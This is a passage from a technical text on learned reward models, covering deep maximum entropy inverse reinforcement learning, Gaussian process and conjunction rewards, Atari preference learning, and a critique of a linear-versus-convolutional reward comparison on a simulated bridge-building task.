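The part of the input that can affect an output is the output's receptive field. It is three by three in this example, and a second layer of three-by-three filters would widen it to five by five. Filters that move more than one position at a time widen it faster. In the Atari reward network of Christiano and colleagues, the four layers have filters 7, 5, 3 and 3 pixels wide, which move 3, 2, 1 and 1 positions at a time. The receptive field after the fourth layer is therefore

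$$1 + 6 + (4 \times 3) + (2 \times 6) + (2 \times 6) = 43$$

pixels across, about half the width of the 84-pixel image. The four layers together have about 14,000 weights, while a single unit connected to every pixel of the four input frames would have 28,224.

A deep reward network can output a map of rewards or a single number. Wulfmeier and colleagues used a fully convolutional network, which gives every square its own reward. The Atari network gives one reward to the whole screen. The 64 units after its convolutional layers don't share weights across positions, so they can combine events on opposite sides of the screen.

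A fully convolutional reward model gives the same local pattern the same reward wherever it occurs, and ignores everything outside the receptive field. The first property is a problem in the wall-building task, because a block is valuable only on the chosen row. The designer can fix this by adding a channel that marks the row. Without that channel, a filter can't distinguish the chosen row from any other, except perhaps by the zeros around the edge of the grid.

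### Learning from visits

Wulfmeier and colleagues trained networks on demonstrations with a rule called maximum entropy deep inverse reinforcement learning. It builds on a model that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, in which the probability that a demonstrator takes a path ζ grows exponentially with the path's total reward R(ζ):

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{R(\zeta')}$$

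If there are only two possible paths, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The demonstrator doesn't have to be perfect, since paths slightly worse than the best are only slightly less likely. When moves have random outcomes, each path's term also includes the probability of those outcomes. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) shows that when the reward is linear, this distribution is the closest to the environment's own dynamics among all those that match the demonstrated feature totals.

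Let μ_D(s) be the average number of times that a demonstration visits state s. The average log-probability of the demonstrations, leaving out terms that don't depend on the reward, is

$$L = \sum_s \mu_D(s)\, r(s) - \ln Z$$

Raising r(s) slightly increases the first term in proportion to μ_D(s). It increases ln Z in proportion to the number of visits to s that the model expects, because each path contributes its own visits weighted by its probability:

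$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(s)} = \mu_D(s) - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, n_\zeta(s) = \mu_D(s) - E[\mu(s)]$$

Here n_ζ(s) is the number of times path ζ visits s. The reward of a state should therefore rise if the demonstrator goes there more often than the model expects, and fall if the demonstrator goes there less often. The chain rule turns this into a gradient for the network's parameters θ:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - E[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial \theta}$$

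Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network, gives the last factor. For a linear reward, that factor is the feature vector φ(s), so the gradient equals the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected ones. The gradient is zero when the two totals match, which is the condition Abbeel and Ng used. Linear maximum entropy learning is thus the special case where the network has one layer, with a single output connected directly to the features.

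Suppose two equally long routes lead to a goal. Route A crosses a square with a tower on slippery blocks, and route B crosses one with a tower on high-friction blocks. Four out of five demonstrations take route A. If all rewards start at zero, the model assigns each route a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 at A's square and −0.3 at B's. With the hidden units from the tower network, training raises the output weight on h_low and lowers the one on h_high. The error reaches zero when the reward at A's square exceeds the reward at B's by ln 4, or about 1.39.

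A linear model with features t and f receives no signal about the tower, because both squares have one and the errors cancel. It receives a signal of −0.3 for friction and can match the demonstrations by penalizing high friction. It would then also avoid high-friction squares that have no tower.

The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pass every state's features through the network to get its reward.
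2. Find the policy that the model predicts for these rewards. The algorithm repeatedly computes Q(s, a) = r(s) + E[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state, and V(s) = ln Σ e^{Q(s, a)}, summing over the actions. When the values settle, the probability of action a in state s is e^{Q(s, a) − V(s)}.
3. Start from the initial state and carry the probabilities forward step by step to get the expected number of visits to each state.
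4. Subtract the expected visits from the demonstrated ones, backpropagate the difference and update the weights. A penalty on large weights discourages overfitting.

The second step solves a planning problem at every update and requires known transition probabilities. In large or continuous spaces, computing Z exactly is infeasible. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) instead samples paths from another distribution and reweights them, and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on that approach. Even in small problems, the visit counts can be wrong. Snoswell and colleagues found that the originally published algorithms for the linear case only approximate these counts when moves have random outcomes. Exact counts led to better rewards in their experiments.

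*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) dates the first deep reward models to 2010, when two groups used backpropagation to learn costs from sensor data. In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues contributed a simple training rule that works with any network architecture, and *Watch This* (2016) applied it to path planning in cities.

### Boosting, conjunctions and Gaussian processes

Researchers had also learned nonlinear rewards without deep networks. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2006), Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues began with a linear cost (a negative reward) and added features to it one at a time. In each round, the algorithm fits the current model and plans the lowest-cost path. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the squares on that path from those on the demonstrated path, and the classifier's output becomes a new feature. *Learning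 to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) describes the principle as raising the cost along the planned path and lowering it along the demonstrated one. The deep training rule corrects the reward in the same direction, but it changes all the features at once instead of adding new ones to a fixed set.

Ratliff and colleagues tested boosting on routes that people had drawn on overhead images. The input features were the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The best linear cost function was nearly uniform, so the planner drew straight lines. Boosting did much better, and the first feature it learned was largely a road detector. On a large off-road robot, a cost function learned by boosting from 301 examples outperformed one that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests.

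Boosting can fail when many of the input features are irrelevant. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) compared methods in a highway simulator where the demonstrator drove fast except in the right lane. The demonstrator's average speed was 2.41, while policies trained on linear and boosted rewards both averaged 1.07. When boosting started from a single feature that the researchers knew to be relevant, the average rose to 2.41. This matched the demonstrator's average even though the method had not learned the interaction between speed and lane, and the car sometimes sped in the right lane.

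Their own method builds features by joining simple conditions with "and", such as "speed above 2 and in the right lane". It assumes that the demonstrations are optimal, so it tends to find overly complicated rewards when they aren't. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) allows for imperfect demonstrators and uses a prior that favours having few of these conjunctions. The learned reward is still a weighted sum and is easy to read, but some rewards require a very long list of conjunctions.

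A Gaussian process takes a different approach, based on the assumption that states with similar features have similar rewards. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, measured the similarity of two feature vectors x and x′ by

$$k(x, x') = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i (x_i - x'_i)^2\Big)$$

The method learns rewards at a set of reference points and predicts the reward of any other state from its similarity to them. It also learns a λ for each feature, which measures how much that feature matters, so it can shrink the λ of an irrelevant feature towards zero. Each training step inverts a matrix with one row and one column per reference point, so doubling the number of points makes the inversion take about eight times as much computation. Training can also get stuck in local optima, so Levine and colleagues used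 random restarts.

In one highway driving experiment, the demonstrator drove as fast as possible but slowed down near police. With yes-or-no features, a Gaussian process reward model did only slightly better than earlier methods on the stretch of road used for training, but much better on new stretches. The earlier methods' rewards reproduced the demonstrations without capturing that speed is bad only near police.

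Levine and colleagues chose tasks that would be hard for linear rewards. They expected linear methods to do about as well where good features already existed. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) found that the linear method needed fewer examples when suitable features were available, but the Gaussian process could work with much cruder features.

### Objectworld

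Objectworld, which Levine and colleagues introduced for the Gaussian process, is a grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward is positive on squares within 3 steps of a colour 1 object and within 2 steps of a colour 2 object, negative on squares near only a colour 1 object, and zero elsewhere. Other colours don't affect the reward. Being near colour 1 is therefore good or bad depending on whether a colour 2 object is also near, just as the tower is good or bad depending on friction.

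Wulfmeier and colleagues used a 32-by-32 grid in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. They tried two sets of features. The first gave the distance to the nearest object of each colour, and the second indicated whether that distance was below each threshold from 1 to 32. Their network had two hidden layers of rectified linear units and filters of width one, so each square's reward depended only on its own features. They generated demonstrations from the optimal policy but made 30% of the actions random. In the original Objectworld, the 30% randomness affected the moves themselves, which sometimes went in the wrong direction.

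The metric was expected value difference, the gap in true reward between the optimal and learned policies, computed on both the training grids and new grids with the objects in different places.

The linear model could not represent the reward well on either set of features. The Gaussian process learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the deep network caught up when given more. In the original experiments, 16 demonstrations of eight steps each were enough for the Gaussian process to do as well as the true reward. The Gaussian process's assumption suits this task because squares at similar distances from the two colours usually have the same reward.

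Adding distractor colours did little harm to either model, but the network overfitted slightly more. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the network using some of its capacity to fit noise in the irrelevant features. They suggest two possible remedies: dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and averaging several networks.

They didn't run the conjunction model on Objectworld, but Choi and Kim had already done so with four colours. It matched the Gaussian process on optimal demonstrations and did better when 20% of the demonstrated choices were random. It needed four conjunctions, compared with 21 for the 2010 method. The two with the largest weights in magnitude were "near colour 1 and near colour 2", at 8.61, and "near colour 1 and not near colour 2", at −11.53. These two rules define the true reward, and it would be much harder to check whether a deep network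 that did equally well had learned them.

### Binaryworld

In Binaryworld, the reward depends on whether exactly four or exactly five of nine neighbouring cells are blue. Here the deep network clearly outperformed the other models on both the training grids and new ones.

The Gaussian process predicted rewards poorly because similar patterns often have opposite rewards. Changing one cell in a pattern with four blue cells gives either five blue cells, with a negative reward, or three, with a reward of zero, so none of the nine most similar patterns has the same reward. Two patterns with four blue cells each do have the same reward, but they can differ in as many as eight cells. If every λ and β is 1, the similarity is 0.61 for patterns that differ in one cell and 0.02 for those that differ in eight. Changing the λ values can't help much, because all nine cells matter equally. After 128 demonstrations,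 the Gaussian process predicted the right reward for some of the patterns it was trained on, but was inaccurate on new ones.

Conjunctions also did badly. A condition like "these four cells are blue" doesn't rule out a fifth, so a conjunction has to specify all nine cells to pick out a pattern with exactly four. 252 of these conjunctions would be enough to represent the reward, but that is still far too many to learn one by one. Wulfmeier and colleagues give the number as 512, one for every pattern, but 260 of those patterns have a reward of zero and don't need a conjunction.

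A network can represent the reward with just four hidden units. Let N be the number of blue cells, which a unit can compute by giving all nine cells a weight of 1. Then

$$r = \max(0, N-3) - 3\max(0, N-4) + 3\max(0, N-5) - \max(0, N-6)$$

equals 1 when N is 4, −1 when N is 5 and 0 for every other count. For example, at N = 6 the terms are 3 − 6 + 3 − 0 = 0. The units respond to the count and not to the individual pattern, so what the network learns from one arrangement of four blue cells applies to all 126. A trained network may arrive at different units, but it was accurate on patterns that the Gaussian process got wrong.

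| Reward model | Objectworld | Binaryworld |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Can't represent the reward | Can't represent the reward |
| Logical conjunctions | About as good as the Gaussian process | Poor, because it needs hundreds of conjunctions |
| Gaussian process | Good with few demonstrations | Needs many more demonstrations |
| Deep network | As good, with more demonstrations | Best |

Wulfmeier and colleagues designed Binaryworld to be hard for the existing methods, so its results aren't evidence that deep networks are better for modelling most human preferences. Together, the two benchmarks show that the best model is the one whose assumptions suit the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) stacks Gaussian processes in layers to combine their advantages with those of deep networks. The resulting model can learn features from smaller data sets than deep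 networks usually require.

The network also has a speed advantage because, once trained, it takes the same time to score a state however many demonstrations it learned from. A Gaussian process takes longer as the number of reference points grows, and complicated rewards need more of them.

### Raw input and wider filters

In these experiments, the designers had already computed each square's distances or its neighbours' colours. Wulfmeier and colleagues also ran both benchmarks with raw input, in which each square's channels record only what is on that square. The network for the raw input had five layers, with three-by-three filters in the first two, and had to learn the spatial features itself.

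If the other three layers have width one, each reward depends on a five-by-five block of squares. This is more than enough for Binaryworld, but it is just enough for Objectworld only if "within 3" means strictly less than 3, as it does in Choi and Kim's version. An object exactly three squares away in a straight line would be outside the block, so the network could not learn to respond to it.

The raw-input network needed more demonstrations because it had more parameters to learn, but its performance approached that of the network with ready-made features. It could not have outperformed that network, since the true reward was a function of exactly those features. Learned features are more useful in tasks where nobody knows the right ones, such as scoring camera images.

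### Atari games

Christiano and colleagues applied convolutional reward networks to such images in 2017, using human comparisons instead of demonstrations. They trained agents on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. They blacked out the score on the screen so that the network couldn't base its rewards on it. To limit overfitting, they averaged three reward networks and used dropout and a penalty on large weights. About five hours of comparisons would have cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, versus $25 for a day of computing.

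In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or came close to an agent trained directly on the game's score. In Seaquest and Q*bert, they eventually came close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never matched the agent trained on the score.

Human comparisons were usually about as useful as synthetic ones or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the game's score. An agent acting at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom scores points to learn from. Human judges favoured any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent a more useful signal. Each result with human feedback comes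 from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

These results show that a convolutional reward can work on raw images, but not how much its depth contributes. The team tested removing the ensemble, the regularisation and the continuing supply of new comparisons, but did not try a simpler reward function. A weighted sum of pixels would almost certainly have failed, because in Pong it would score the ball's position independently of the paddle's. A linear reward on hand-made features, such as the distance between ball and paddle, would have been a harder test. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), combined comparisons with demonstrations and examined how well the learned reward fits the true one.

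Pretrained language models with a linear head have replaced such small networks for scoring text. These models are transformers, which represent interactions through attention. Each token's representation takes in information from each earlier token, in an amount that depends on the content of both tokens. The word "not" can therefore change the contribution of a phrase many words later, without a stack of filters wide enough to span the gap. Transformers still share weights across positions, so they need extra information about where each token is, much as the wall-building network needs a channel to mark the row.

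## Linear and convolutional rewards compared on a bridge-building task

The Atari experiments did not include a simpler reward for comparison. El Amrani's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for the Construction of Spanning Structures*, a 2023–24 student project at the Swiss university EPFL, compared a linear and a convolutional reward on the same task, in which simulated robots built bridges out of blocks. Policies trained on the learned linear rewards completed every bridge, and the policy trained on the convolutional reward completed none. However, the two reward models also differed in ways other than capacity, and several of those differences could explain the result.

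### The task and its hand-made reward

The task comes from Vallat's master's thesis, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Assembly of a Spanning Structure* (2023). Two supports stand on a grid of equilateral triangles, separated by a gap measured in triangle widths. Two robot arms must connect them with hexagonal blocks that only gravity and friction hold together. The arms take turns, with one holding the last block while the other places a new block against it, and then the first lets go. After every move, a simulator checks whether some combination of compression and friction forces can balance every block. An episode ends when a stable bridge connects the supports, the structure collapses, two blocks collide, or the arms run out of blocks.

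In *Reinforcement learning for scaffold-free construction of spanning structures*, Vallat, Wang and colleagues (2023) later built two of the resulting designs with real robot arms, after gluing sandpaper to the blocks to match the simulated friction.

The reward is a weighted sum of six features:

| Feature | Value for each block placed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Always 1 | −0.2 |
| Closer | 1 if the block narrows the gap | 0.4 |
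| Success | 1 if it completes a stable bridge | 5 |
| Failure | 1 if it causes a collapse or collision | −2 |
| Sides | Number of faces where it touches other blocks | 0.05 |
| Opposing sides | Number of opposite faces in contact | 0 |

Success and Failure are enough to define the task, but an agent that receives only these two signals learns slowly because it rarely completes a bridge by chance. The other features give it feedback as it builds. A block that narrows the gap and touches one face earns −0.2 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.25, while one that touches one face without narrowing the gap earns −0.15. Closer adds the same reward however small the improvement, so the agent earns most by approaching the other side in many small steps. Vallat notes that this favours a semicircle, which is also a good shape for an arch. He chose the weights by trying several sets, and warns that with a fixed penalty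 per action, an agent sometimes learns to fail early to avoid further penalties.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

El Amrani set out to learn these weights instead of tuning them by hand. The grid was 15 by 15, the gaps ranged from 1 to 7, and each bridge could use up to 15 blocks. The friction coefficient was 0.7, high enough to make most gaps fairly easy to bridge.

In each of 20 rounds, El Amrani trained the policy for 1,000 episodes on the current reward model, collected comparisons of the new episodes, and refitted the reward model to the most recent 100 comparisons. The whole run used 400 comparisons, each between two complete episodes, since watching a bridge being built takes only a few seconds. In most runs the feedback was synthetic, and the episode with the higher total under Vallat's reward was always marked as preferred.

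The linear model learned weights for the six features, starting from random values. After each training step, El Amrani subtracted the mean from the weights and rescaled them to the length of Vallat's weight vector, 5.40. The convolutional network (CNN) received a picture of the structure whose seven channels marked the edges of the blocks, the supports, the block each robot was holding, the support each block was connected to and the last block placed. It had four convolutional layers with 64 channels each, followed by three fully connected layers. The convolutional layers alone contain more than 110,000 weights.

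After each run, El Amrani trained a new policy on the finished reward and scored it with Vallat's reward over 100 episodes:

| Reward used for training | Average return | Success rate | Time to learn the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallat's weights | 6.03 | 100% | – |
| Linear, random pairs | 6.17 | 100% | 2 days 13 hours |
| Linear, pairs chosen by disagreement | 6.05 | 100% | 3 days 13 hours |
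| Linear, comparisons by a person | 5.00 | 100% | Stopped after 11 rounds |
| CNN, random pairs | −1.32 | 0% | 5 days 8 hours |

In the disagreement run, El Amrani fitted three linear models, generated twice as many pairs as needed and kept the half on which the models disagreed most. This took a day longer and brought no clear benefit.

The learned linear reward did slightly better (by 0.14) than the reward that produced its training data, but this doesn't mean its bridges were better. Vallat's reward gives 0.25 for each block that narrows the gap, so a slightly longer route can get a higher return. El Amrani shows one bridge with an unnecessary block on top.

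These success rates are for policies that always take the action they rate highest. During training, the policy instead samples actions according to their probabilities. On gaps of 6 and 7, its success rate during training levelled off at about 60% with the learned reward, compared with 90% with Vallat's reward. Small differences in the reliability of each placement add up over a whole bridge. If a bridge takes six blocks and one bad placement ruins it, a 90% success rate requires each placement to be right 98% of the time, while 60% requires only 92%.

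### What subtracting the mean does to the weights

El Amrani also subtracts the mean, 0.54, from each of Vallat's weights before comparing them with the learned weights. The last two columns below contain the weights learned from synthetic and human comparisons.

| Feature | Vallat's weights | Minus their mean | Equivalent weights with zero mean | Synthetic | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | −0.20 | −0.74 | −0.20 | −0.84 | 0.41 |
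| Closer | 0.40 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Success | 5.00 | 4.46 | 3.38 | 3.44 | 3.07 |
| Failure | −2.00 | −2.54 | −3.63 | −2.80 | −3.78 |
| Sides | 0.05 | −0.49 | 0.05 | −0.18 | −1.25 |
| Opposing sides | 0.00 | −0.54 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.78 |

The learned weight on Closer has the right sign, since Vallat's actual weight was 0.4. The sign looks wrong in this comparison (0.74 instead of −0.14) because subtracting the mean made Vallat's weight negative. El Amrani treats the sign as an error and attributes it to the weight's high starting value of 3.46.

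Subtracting 0.54 from every weight changes a step's reward by 0.54 for each unit of each feature, so it can change which behaviour the reward favours. Christiano and colleagues had instead shifted the rewards themselves to an average of zero, which changes every step's reward by the same amount. A block that narrows the gap and touches one face gets a reward of 0.25 under Vallat's weights but −1.37 under the shifted ones. A six-block bridge then has a return of about −4.3, while failing on the first block gives about −3.8. An agent trained on the shifted weights would get a higher return by knocking the structure down at once than by building any bridge longer than about five blocks. The shifted weights allow a return of at most 4.46, so El Amrani evidently used the original weights to compute the reported returns of about 6.

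A mean of zero does not itself prevent the model from learning the right reward. Nearly every episode ends in either success or failure, so subtracting 1.625 from the weights for those two outcomes lowers nearly every return by the same amount and leaves the comparisons unchanged. The resulting equivalent weights, shown in the fourth column, have a mean of zero. The learned weights for Success and Closer are nearer to these than to the weights El Amrani used as the standard.

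The weight on Closer is still too large relative to Success, and El Amrani blames this for the superfluous block and the lower success rate on wide gaps. The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation for the superfluous block, because under the learned weights an extra block that narrows the gap lowers the reward by 0.84 − 0.74 + 0.18 = 0.28, whereas under Vallat's weights it raises the reward. The explanation is more plausible for the lower success rate. Vallat observed that a large Closer bonus leads to more direct constructions, and in his experiments a straight line of blocks could only cross gaps of up to 4.

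### Why the convolutional reward failed

El Amrani attributes the result to the CNN needing many more episodes to converge, which is a reasonable guess. The CNN had many thousands of times as many weights to fit as the linear model, from the same 400 comparisons, and its learning rate was about a third as high. The Atari networks had 5,500 comparisons per game. The CNN took longer to run because its computation was heavier, and it received no additional data in that time. But El Amrani did not test the explanation by running the CNN for longer or with more comparisons, and there are other possible explanations.

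One explanation is that the CNN had nothing extra to learn. The synthetic feedback came from a weighted sum of the same six features that the linear model received, so the linear model could represent the true reward almost exactly. The small mismatch arose because El Amrani's formula for synthetic preferences adds up rewards without discounting, while the fitted model discounts them. The CNN could at best have tied, so the experiment can't show how the two models would compare on a preference that a weighted sum can't express. The choice of feedback explains why the CNN didn't outperform the linear model, but not why its success rate was zero.

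The linear model also received Success and Failure as features computed by the physics simulator, whereas the CNN had to infer from a picture whether a structure would stand, which depends on the balance of forces across all the blocks. El Amrani describes the CNN's output as the reward for a "configuration of the environment", which leaves it unclear whether the network's input included the chosen action or its result. If the input showed only the structure before the move, the network could not have distinguished a block that completes the bridge from one that brings it down.

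The scale of the reward may also have mattered. The synthetic feedback contained no noise, so it did not determine the scale. El Amrani rescaled the linear model's weights to fix the scale, partly because the policy-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, is sensitive to it. The algorithm adds to the reward a bonus for acting randomly, which dominates if the rewards are very small. The project describes no such rescaling for the CNN.

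The learner also had settings chosen for Vallat's reward. It raised any value estimate below −2, the reward for failure, to −2. If the CNN gave every placement a reward of around −3, good and bad moves would all have been valued at −2. Moderate differences in scale were probably harmless, since the published weights from the disagreement run have a length of only 3.25 and the policy trained on them still completed every bridge, but a CNN's output could be off by much more.

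El Amrani had a single graphics processor and ran most of the tests only once, so an unlucky starting point could also explain the CNN's failure. A second run would help check this, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain the result. The CNN's policy failed at every gap size, even a gap of 1, which an agent placing blocks at random would presumably cross now and then. This suggests that the reward was misleading or that the learner couldn't use it, not just that the reward was slightly inaccurate. El Amrani doesn't report the CNN's accuracy on new comparisons, which would help distinguish a misleading reward from one the learner couldn't use.

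### Comparisons by a person

El Amrani also trained a linear reward on a person's comparisons, but technical problems ended the run after 11 of the 20 rounds. The policy trained on this reward completed every bridge, but its return of 5.00 was about a point lower than the other policies' returns. Success alone earns 5, so the remaining features added up to roughly zero. The bridges probably contained more blocks that did nothing to narrow the gap. When the policies sampled their actions, this one did slightly better on wide gaps than those trained on synthetic feedback, but worse on narrow gaps.

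The person's comparisons led to positive weights on Action and Opposing sides. In the early rounds, most attempts failed on the first or second block, so the person tended to prefer the more elaborate structure, even if some of its blocks made no sense. Both weights were falling when the run stopped. El Amrani thinks these weights hurt the policy on narrow gaps by encouraging complex structures.

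The weights are hard to interpret one at a time, because every new block also touches at least one face. With weights of 0.41 for Action and −1.25 for Sides, an extra block that doesn't narrow the gap lowers the reward by 0.84. Extra blocks therefore did not generally increase the finished reward, despite the positive weight on Action.

However, the person's judgements may contain a real interaction, because more blocks are a sign of progress in a failed attempt but a waste in a successful one. A linear reward has only one weight for Action, so it can't represent both judgements, and the fitted weight will depend on how many of the last 100 comparisons involve failures. As the policy improves and failures become rarer, the weight should fall, which is what El Amrani saw. A seventh feature, the number of blocks in a completed bridge, would let the model score the two cases differently. One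 interrupted run with one person isn't enough to show that this happened, but it is a more direct hint of a missing interaction than anything in the synthetic experiments.

### Towers at low friction

El Amrani suggests that a linear reward may be too simple for harder versions of the task, such as a gap of 7 with the friction coefficient lowered to 0.5. The blocks then slip on the supports unless the robots first build a small vertical tower on each one. This resembles the earlier algebraic example, which no weighted sum of tower and friction could represent. El Amrani cites Vallat and colleagues as having shown that the task is challenging for a linear reward.

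The original experiments don't support such a specific claim. In Vallat's thesis, agents trained for 40,000 episodes on gaps of 1 to 7 with a friction of 0.5, and never completed a bridge that needed supporting pillars. The experiment compared one policy controlling both arms with two independent policies, but every agent had the same linear reward, so the results can't show that a nonlinear one would have helped. The shorter account by Vallat and colleagues contains no pillar experiment, though it shows a flat bridge failing because friction at the support was too weak.

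Another of Vallat's experiments used the same reward and friction but added an hourglass-shaped block that reduces the need for friction. Agents then bridged some gaps of 5 to 7, so low friction and a linear reward together were not enough to make these gaps impossible.

A reward lacks expressiveness if no choice of weights would rank the desired behaviour first. It lacks guidance if it ranks that behaviour first but gives the agent too few useful signals along the way. Towers at low friction look like a guidance problem, because Success already depends on friction. The simulator sets Success to 1 only if the finished bridge stands.

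For example, suppose the bridge needs two towers of three blocks each and then seven more blocks to cross the gap. Under Vallat's weights, the tower blocks subtract 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, the other blocks add 7 × 0.25 = 1.75, and success adds 5, for a total of 5.85. An attempt without towers that collapses on its third block gets about −1.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 1.4 and −1.3, so the bridge with towers still scores higher. But an agent will discover this only if it happens to complete such a bridge. If a quarter of the possible placements are right at each step, an agent acting at random will get all 13 right about once in 67 million episodes. Until then, the reward slightly penalises each tower block and gives a bonus for each block that reaches across the gap.

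In the same experiment, Vallat also found that the agent did worse on gaps of 3 and 4 than on a gap of 5, because it took the largest immediate reward by placing a block at the edge of each support. With a gap of 3, this made the bridge impossible to finish. The bonus for Sides was meant to encourage sturdy buttresses, but when the agent couldn't find a way across, it collected the bonus by filling the available space with blocks.

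If friction is 0.5 in every episode, the reward doesn't need an interaction between towers and friction. Adding tower height as a seventh feature with a positive weight could provide the missing guidance, though it would have to stop adding reward once the towers were high enough. An interaction becomes useful when a single reward has to give this guidance at several levels of friction. Even then, the CNN could not have learned it, because none of its seven input channels contained the friction coefficient.

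Errors in the weights could also be mistaken for a lack of expressiveness. Under the weights that El Amrani's linear model learned from synthetic feedback, the 13-block bridge has a return of about −4.6, compared with −3.8 for failing on the first block. Training on this reward at low friction would discourage a policy from building the towers, even though Vallat's weights on the same six features favour them. The errors did little harm at high friction because the bridges were shorter.

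### Later work on construction

Research from the same groups has continued to use simple rewards and has put more effort into guidance and exploration. In *Learning to Build* (2026), Wang, Kirschner and colleagues trained a policy to reach target points with square and trapezoidal blocks while avoiding obstacles. They represented each block as a 64-by-64 image, and its reward was a weighted sum of the pixels it covered. Rewarding the policy only for reaching the target would have severely slowed learning, so they used a reward that increased smoothly towards the target. They also subtracted a small penalty for the material used.

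Five training runs solved 13 to 14 of the 15 tasks on average, and one policy from these runs solved all 15. Its solutions included arches and, in one task, a counterweight that let the structure lean out far enough to reach the target. A counterweight, like a tower, is useful only for its effect on the rest of the structure, and the policy discovered it even though the reward had no term for counterweights. However, the simulator removed unstable placements before the policy chose, so the agent never had to learn from collapses.

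Vallat, Kamgarpour and Parascho (2026), in *Learning to build covering structures with continuous adjustments*, moved to three-dimensional arches. Their reward is proportional to the area each new block covers, with −1 for a collapse. They trained most policies at a friction coefficient of 0.3, and built a real arch with a policy trained at 0.15. A coefficient of 0.15 is far below the level at which El Amrani expected a linear reward to work poorly, but the arch didn't need towers because its blocks were wedge-shaped and it started from a sloping ground block. Policies still earned higher returns when friction was higher.

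Other methods keep the sparse reward and change where or how the agent practises. *Learning to Assemble with Alternative Plans* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a training curriculum to deal with sparse rewards when robots assemble a given structure. In a bridge-building project, *Learning Design and Construction with Varying-Sized Materials* (2022), the robot starts some episodes from half-finished structures it has built before, because it might rarely reach them again from scratch. None of these projects compares linear and nonlinear rewards, but they show that developers can make hard construction tasks learnable without a more expressive reward.

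### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A quick first test of the low-friction question would be to design a bridge with towers by hand, place its blocks in the simulator at a friction of 0.5, and add up the linear reward. If the total is higher than that of anything the trained agent builds, the reward ranks the designs correctly and the agent has failed to find the better one. The next step would be to start some training episodes with the towers already in place. If the agent then learns to finish the bridge, and later to build it from nothing, the linear reward was expressive enough. El Amrani's set-up requires each new block to touch the last one placed, and this rule would have to change so that the robots could start a second tower on the far support.

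The CNN's failure calls for a different set of tests, each with at least five random starting points:

- Measure how often the trained CNN predicts the winner in new comparisons. An accuracy near 50% would point to the fitting of the reward, while a high accuracy would point to scale or to errors in the rewards of single steps.
- Rescale the CNN's rewards to the same mean and spread as Vallat's, and train a new policy on them. This requires no new comparisons.
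- Train the CNN for longer on the same 400 comparisons, and separately on 4,000 or 40,000. Synthetic comparisons cost nothing except computing time, and the two runs would distinguish a lack of training from a lack of data.
- Give the six features to a small nonlinear network. If it does as well as the linear model, the CNN's difficulty lay in working from a picture and not in being nonlinear.

Even a CNN that passed all of these tests could at best tie with the linear model if the feedback came from Vallat's reward. Testing whether extra capacity helps would require a synthetic judge with a preference that a weighted sum of the six features can't express, such as preferring more blocks in failed attempts and fewer in successful ones. The researcher could then compare three models on the same feedback: the original linear reward, a linear reward with the missing product added as a feature,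 and the CNN. If the second model did as well as the third, one additional feature would have been enough.

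## How data and training length limit what is learned

Approximation error is the gap between the true reward and the closest function that the model can represent. A linear reward can fail for this reason even with unlimited comparisons, if the person's preferences contain interactions that the features leave out. Estimation error is the gap between the closest representable function and the one that training finds from limited data. This error can make a convolutional reward fail with 400 comparisons, even if some setting of its weights matches the true reward exactly. Adding capacity usually reduces approximation error and increases estimation error, whereas adding data reduces only estimation error.

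### When a flexible model overtakes a linear one

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two errors for deep reward networks. Let l(r) be the average log-probability that a reward function r gives to people's choices in new comparisons, and let l̂(r) be the same average over the comparisons in the data. If r* is the true reward and r̂ is the network that fits the data best, then

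$$l(r^*) - l(\hat r) \;\le\; 2\sup_{r}\big|l(r)-\hat l(r)\big| \;+\; \inf_{r}\big[l(r^*)-l(r)\big]$$

where r ranges over all the networks in the class. The first term on the right limits the estimation error. It is twice the largest gap, for any network in the class, between its fit to the data and its fit to new comparisons. A bigger class contains more networks that fit the data well by luck. The second term is the approximation error, which is zero if the class contains the true reward.

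The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of features. Nine yes-or-no features have 9 single effects, 36 pairs and 84 triples. Including larger products, up to the product of all nine, there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 terms. Twenty features have 20 single effects, 190 pairs and more than a million terms in all.

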